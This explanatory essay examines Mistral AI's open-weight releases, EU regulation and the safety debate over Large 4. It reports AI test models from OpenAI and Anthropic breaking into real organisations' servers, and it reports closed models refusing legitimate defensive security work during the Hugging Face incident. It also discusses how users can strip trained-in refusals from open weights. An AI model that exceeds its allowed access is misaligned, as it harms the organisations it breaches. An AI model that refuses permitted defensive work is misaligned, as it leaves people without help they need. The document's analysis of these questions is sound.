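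In his 2026 testimony, published by the Assemblée nationale, Mensch gave the more general answer that regulation favours large companies, as Herblin-Stoop did in Paris. He said Mistral could afford the five people it employed on compliance, but the same burden would deter someone starting a company. On this view, Mistral was lobbying against the interests of the American giants even if they wanted the same text. The argument is plausible for small firms, but it doesn't explain why the largest models should also have been exempt from binding duties.

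Mistral has since gone back and forth on its flagship models:

| Flagship | Release | Public weights | Free commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | Yes, except for selling hosted access |

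For almost two years, businesses had to pay for Mistral's best model, though the company kept publishing the weights of smaller ones. By the time Large 3 came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away strong models. That made it harder to charge for a closed model of similar quality and may be why Mistral released Large 3 with open weights.

In *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, Rémi Bourgeot, an economist at the French think tank IRIS, argued that the concessions made for Mistral's sake mainly concerned open source and could therefore help its future open-source competitors. He gave Mistral more credit for the exemption than the evidence supports, but he was right about the competitors, most of which turned out to be Chinese.

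Mistral's Large 4 shows how hard other open models are to beat. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the preview about level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but found that comparable open models completed a task for less than a quarter of the price. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. That matched GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been considered the best open model in the world. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent.

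Mistral also says that Large 4 uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. This lowers the bill only if the price per token is not much higher:

cost per task = tokens per task × price per token

Large 4 uses 53 percent as many tokens as GLM-5.3, so it is cheaper to use as long as its price per token is less than about 1.9 times GLM-5.3's. A higher price per token could easily cancel out the savings from using fewer tokens.

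Customers gain the most from this rivalry. They can compare two trillion-parameter-class models, run either one themselves and switch when a better one appears. Firms that host models gain too, though less from Large 4, because its licence requires them to make a deal with Mistral before selling access. Mistral gains publicity and a way to reach companies that distrust closed services, but it has to pay for its own training and then compete with Chinese models that anyone can download, one of which Mistral now hosts itself.

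Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, gave Nolan two reasons to prefer Large 4 anyway. Someone could adjust a Chinese model to leak a company's secrets, and Chinese models may face export controls in future. The first reason is awkward for Mistral's case on transparency. The weights of Chinese open models are public, so if having the weights were enough to check a model, a buyer could look for the hidden behaviour. But testers can miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers, including in Mistral's models. Export controls could stop a company from getting the next Chinese model, but not from using one it has already downloaded.

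### Sovereignty

Mistral's best evidence comes from June 2026, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. A month earlier, Mensch had told the deputies that the danger of a cut-off was not theoretical. Stock told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", and that business continuity had become the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare.

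A company running an open model on its own servers would have noticed nothing in June, but it would also have been using a weaker model. Large 4 trails Mythos 5.1 by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench, which gives some idea of the gap in coding ability. Many companies may accept a weaker model for the security of running it themselves, or keep an open model in reserve for emergencies.

Open weights do not remove Mistral's dependence on American hardware, however. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centre in France, but on American chips, and its next expansion relies on thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors. If the US government stopped the sale of these chips to Europe, existing machines would keep running existing models, but Mistral would struggle to train new models or serve more customers.

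Mistral also depends on foreign money. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that venture capital funds held under 30 percent of the company, and that it would have been delighted to take European funds but there weren't any. He put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at 50 billion dollars over five years. Mistral wants a gigawatt by around 2030, and its record funding round in September 2026 raised 3 billion euros. It therefore needs other investors for large sites, and Mensch said that without foreign ones "we could build nothing". One such investor is MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund behind a planned campus near Paris in which Mistral has a very small share.

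Under oath, he asked himself whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on non-European companies, and replied, "The answer is obviously no." He wanted Europe to have bargaining power instead, which is a sensible goal but more modest than the control Mistral advertises. A country with bargaining power can impose consequences on a foreign government that switches off its AI, but only full control would remove the risk of a shutoff.

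In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. Under their 2024 plan, Mistral was to train its models on Microsoft's servers, so its position has clearly improved. But the companies also agreed to sell Mistral's models together through Microsoft's "sovereign cloud". Azure does not meet the standard of freedom from foreign control that Herblin-Stoop had set out for the deputies ten weeks earlier, because it belongs to an American company. The partners also offer a version that runs with no outside connection. This protects customers much better against a sudden cut-off, though an American company still supplies and maintains the software around the model.

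Either open weights or a European company with European data centres would have been enough to protect a German insurer in June 2026 from the American order to Anthropic. The insurer would have been safe running Large 3 on its own servers. It would have been equally safe renting a closed Mistral model from a data centre that Mistral runs in France, because an order to Anthropic does not bind Mistral.

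They protect against different things in the longer run. The insurer could keep Large 3 whatever happened to Mistral, but might lose the rented model if an American company bought Mistral. (Mensch says Mistral turns down buyers and plans to go public eventually.) But a downloaded model doesn't improve. Someone has to train its successor, and if Chinese and American developers stopped publishing their models, Europe would need a company of its own that could train one. For that purpose, Mistral's staff, revenue and data centres matter more than its licences.

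Mistral AI wrote in August 2026 that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. They can do this with closed models too, under a private contract that gives them a copy that works without Mistral's servers, at least until the contract ends. Publishing the weights is therefore most useful to organisations that have no such contract, and to those that want to keep a model whatever happens to Mistral.

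## Objections to releasing capable models, and Mistral's replies

Critics of open release worry most that it cannot be undone. Organisations that have downloaded Mistral's weights can keep them whatever happens to the company, but so can criminals. If a developer discovers after publication that its model is good at helping people break into hospitals' computers, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

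### The case against release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states the objection in terms that few supporters of open models would dispute. It says that open-weight models benefit research and organisations with little money, but that nobody can recall them after release, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them where no one is monitoring.

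The developer of a closed model can see the requests users send. If an account starts probing a power company's network, the developer can suspend it, and if users find a new way around the model's refusals, the developer can tighten the filters for everyone the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only for customers of its own service. Downloaded copies keep the refusals trained into the weights, but a skilled user can remove them.

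Herblin-Stoop conceded part of this at the Paris hearing in April 2024. *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Ville de Paris, 2024) reports her saying that the difficulty with open source is tracing what people do with Mistral's models. When Meunier returned to the point, Herblin-Stoop explained that many users work for companies or public bodies and use the models without saying so. She was talking about useful applications that Mistral never hears of, and nobody asked her about misuse. But the same difficulty makes Mistral unlikely to notice criminals who hide their use of its models.

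Mensch's general reply, which he gave to TIME in May 2024, was that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively, and that the safest technologies were therefore open-source ones. This is a good argument for an operating system like Linux, where thousands of programmers read the code, somebody reports a flaw, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. It works less well for weights, because nobody can read through them and find the harmful part. A fix also works only if users install it. A hospital will probably switch to a safer version of a model, but someone who uses the old version to write ransomware will keep it.

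Some researchers are looking for safeguards that survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data so that their models never learned the dangerous material. These models were much harder to turn to harmful use than models that had only learned to refuse, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, since a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities can't help anyone fix them.

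### What a release adds

Almost any tool can help a criminal, so the fact that people could misuse a model doesn't settle whether its developer should publish it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

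"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed starting from one specific threat, such as phishing emails. The analyst asks how much harm the threat already causes, how well existing defences work, what evidence there is that the model makes things worse, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the estimate depends on. The paper applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, found that most had skipped some of the steps, and concluded that the research was not good enough to say how large the marginal risk of open models was.

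For example, the bomb instructions that Mistral 7B gave in 2023 add little risk if a search engine can find the same instructions, but more if the model also corrects the user's mistakes.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model dangerous in biology and hacking, because they assumed somebody else would. Their altered model did worse than o3, then a closed OpenAI model. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

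Judging each release by the risk it adds to existing models has a weakness when many companies do it. Each company can point to the previous release as proof that its own adds little, and its own release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten increases in risk that are each too small to object to can add up to a large one. No single developer has much reason to look at the whole series, so a public body has to do it.

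In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that need an expert. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, once its weights were public. Testing after release can help defenders learn what to prepare for, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

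### Mensch in 2024 and in 2026

TIME also asked Mensch whether he could imagine finding abilities in a model that would make him keep it closed. He replied, "Not in the foreseeable future," explaining that Mistral's models had "predictable capabilities".

That same month, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Mensch was not contradicting the commitments if he believed that no Mistral model would come near such a level for years, but outsiders could check that belief only if Mistral published its definition of that level. In March 2025, a month after the deadline,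 the research group METR listed twelve companies that had published such a policy, and Mistral was not one of them.

Mistral (2024) questioned its critics' motives, writing on 29 May that others were using the debate about openness to "entrench the position of incumbent players". Closed developers would profit from limits on open models, so their evidence should be checked carefully, but their motives don't make released weights any easier to recall. The same post introduced a licence that kept businesses from putting some of Mistral's own models into production without a separate agreement.

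By September 2026 Mensch was also warning about the dangers of AI, mainly those posed by his competitors. He told CNBC that the American debate on AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that did not meet its safety standards, and in July Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during tests. Mensch had no plans to slow down, but he said that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral provides such monitoring to its business customers.

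The two statements are compatible, because in 2024 he was speaking about what a model can do and in 2026 about how an agent behaves once it has tools. But agents that surprise their makers weaken the reason he gave TIME. A developer that can't foresee what its model will do with new tools should be less confident that it will never regret a release.

His remedy also works only for customers, such as a bank where Mistral can install monitoring. In his testimony to the Assemblée nationale that May, Mensch described similar safeguards: about ten designers working to keep people involved in decisions, advice to the army on how reliable the tools are, and export controls, which apply to the company's defence work because the technology has both civilian and military uses. None of these does much about a stranger who downloads the weights and builds something else.

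### The release of Large 4

Mistral advertised Large 4 largely on its usefulness for computer security, which makes it a good test of both sides' arguments.

Mistral released the model in two steps. On 6 October 2026, the company opened a preview through its own service. Mistral said that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would meanwhile test the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". It published the weights on 29 October. During the 23 days in between, Mistral could watch how people used the model, block accounts and change its mind about releasing the weights. This is a reasonable answer to part of the critics' case, and better than publishing the weights on the first day.

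The pre-release testing had two weaknesses. In the post announcing the tests, Mistral also promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, so a tester who found a serious problem would have been asking the company to break a public promise. The model also went through three more weeks of reinforcement learning during the tests, which made it much better at coding and, according to Mistral, at defensive security, so anyone who tested only the preview tested a weaker model than the public received. Mistral did keep working with security firms in the meantime, and one of them, Booz Allen, found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. But that result measures how useful the model is, and a dangerous model could do just as well.

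The Large 4 preview solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. It also scored 82 percent on a test in Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index that requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability in an open-source program and then write a fix for it. That was the highest score of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero.

Those two closed models scored so low because they refused to do the task. Reproducing a vulnerability means demonstrating that the flaw can be triggered. Defenders need this to prove that the flaw is real and that the patch works, but attackers need it too, and their requests look much the same. The makers of closed models often choose to have them refuse both. The near-zero scores therefore reflect refusals rather than ability, so Large 4's first place doesn't show that it is the most capable model at this kind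 of work.

LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's tests confirmed Mistral's security claims about the model but exposed gaps in its programming ability. LeMagIT also remarked that publishing the weights had revealed little about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The security company Orange Cyberdefense planned to test the model in depth.

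Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart doesn't support the cyber claim. The released model scored 51 percent on the whole Cyber Index, behind two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (57) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56). This ranking weakens the sales pitch but helps Mistral's argument on marginal risk, since an attacker could already download a model that scores higher on the index. But the average may hide differences between the individual tests, and Large 4's best result came on the test that includes triggering a flaw, the step an attacker cares about.

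Mistral's main evidence of safety is that the released version of Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests from three public sets of test prompts, up from 95 percent for the preview. Among the other open models Mistral tested, Kimi K3 refused 94 percent, GLM-5.3 87 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51 percent. If the figures are right, Mistral has done something difficult, because Large 4 refuses most malicious requests and still does defensive work that some closed models won't.

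But a high refusal rate is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. It was measured on the model as Mistral published it, and the attackers who matter most are those with the skill to change the model. Mistral itself gave its testers a version with less moderation. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is more informative here, because OpenAI measured what the model could do after somebody had tried to make it dangerous.

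An outside test of earlier Mistral models also gave much worse results. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI reported that Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models that accept images as well as text, were 18 to 40 times more likely than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells safety testing and filters, so it profits from alarming results, and both models are much older than Large 4. Even so, the gap was large enough that Mistral's figures for Large 4 deserve an independent check.

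Two practical limits on misuse remain after release. A trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, which is far too much for an ordinary computer, though a criminal group could rent suitable servers. Firms that want to sell access to Large 4 also need a separate licence from Mistral, and Mistral could make monitoring a condition of it. That requirement probably disqualifies Large 4 from the open-source exemption, but it might give Mistral some control over misuse, at least through hosting companies that respect licences.

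### Defenders and attackers

Mistral's best reply to the critics is that defenders need these models too. Closed models may refuse legitimate security work or limit how much of it a customer can do, and a company under attack can't wait for its supplier to reconsider. The company could also lose access altogether, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing tests breached the servers of Hugging Face, the platform where Mistral publishes its weights. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Nolan reported, but these refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

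The case is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help. It also shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every accident, since the models that broke in were OpenAI's. But Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and public weights are only one way to get one. Closed developers could approve security teams in advance and give them a version that refuses less, as Mistral did with its partners before the release. This would suit a large bank better than a small charity that hasn't thought to apply. It would also leave the supplier in control of access, which customers worried about being cut off want to avoid.

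Attackers also use open models. CyberScoop reported in "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not otherwise new, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

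The rise began before Mistral published Large 4, so Large 4 didn't cause it. The finding does show that the critics' concern about open models is more than theoretical. The illegal resale shows that people get unauthorised access to closed models too, but developers can shut down a resold account when they find it, and nobody can shut down a downloaded model. The agency's remark about good practice is only partly reassuring, because many organisations don't follow good practice, and cheaper attacks make smaller organisations worthwhile targets.

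Marginal risk complicates Mistral's defence. If Large 4 gives attackers little because they already have Chinese models, it also gives little to defenders who can use those models, as Hugging Face managed to do with Z.ai's. But a ministry or a bank may refuse to run a Chinese model on its most sensitive systems, while an attacker doesn't care where a model comes from. Large 4 is a real gain for those organisations, and its extra help to attackers is probably small as long as Chinese developers keep publishing models of similar strength. Mistral is trying to build a model clearly better at hacking than any other open one, and releasing it would give attackers more help.

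### What the Code asks before release

Large 4 probably passed the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. If it counts as a systemic-risk model, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which Mistral signed in 2025, sets out what the company should have done before releasing it.

The company must first set out in writing how it assesses risks and at what level it considers them unacceptable. For each model it must then examine at least four dangers: loss of human control over the model, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. Independent evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find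 anyone qualified. The company reports all this to the AI Office when it puts the model on the market.

These duties suit open-weight models and matter more for them, because the developer has only one chance to get them right. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to get around them or alter the model, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A refusal rate on standard prompts is weak evidence of that robustness when anyone can modify the model.

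The duties after release suit open-weight models much less well. A signatory has to monitor how its model affects the world and report serious incidents, within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Mistral can monitor its own service and read public reports, but it can't see what happens on other people's servers. Herblin-Stoop had made the same point about ordinary uses. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, the Code requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mistral could remove Large 4 from Hugging Face and its own service, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

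The Code requires Mistral to give the AI Office its framework and its report on each systemic-risk model. Mistral only has to publish summaries of these documents, and only where the summaries help to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore never learn exactly how Mistral decided that a model's weights were safe to release.

Offering a model through a paid service already counts as putting it on the market, so the report on Large 4 would have been due with the preview on 6 October. The Code also requires a company to redo its assessment before releasing a new version if it has deliberately changed the model in a way that undermines the earlier one. Three weeks of training that made Large 4 much more capable, followed by the switch from a monitored service to a public download, would seem to require a new assessment. Until 29 October, the AI Office could have ordered Mistral to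 keep the model on its own servers and expected the order to work.
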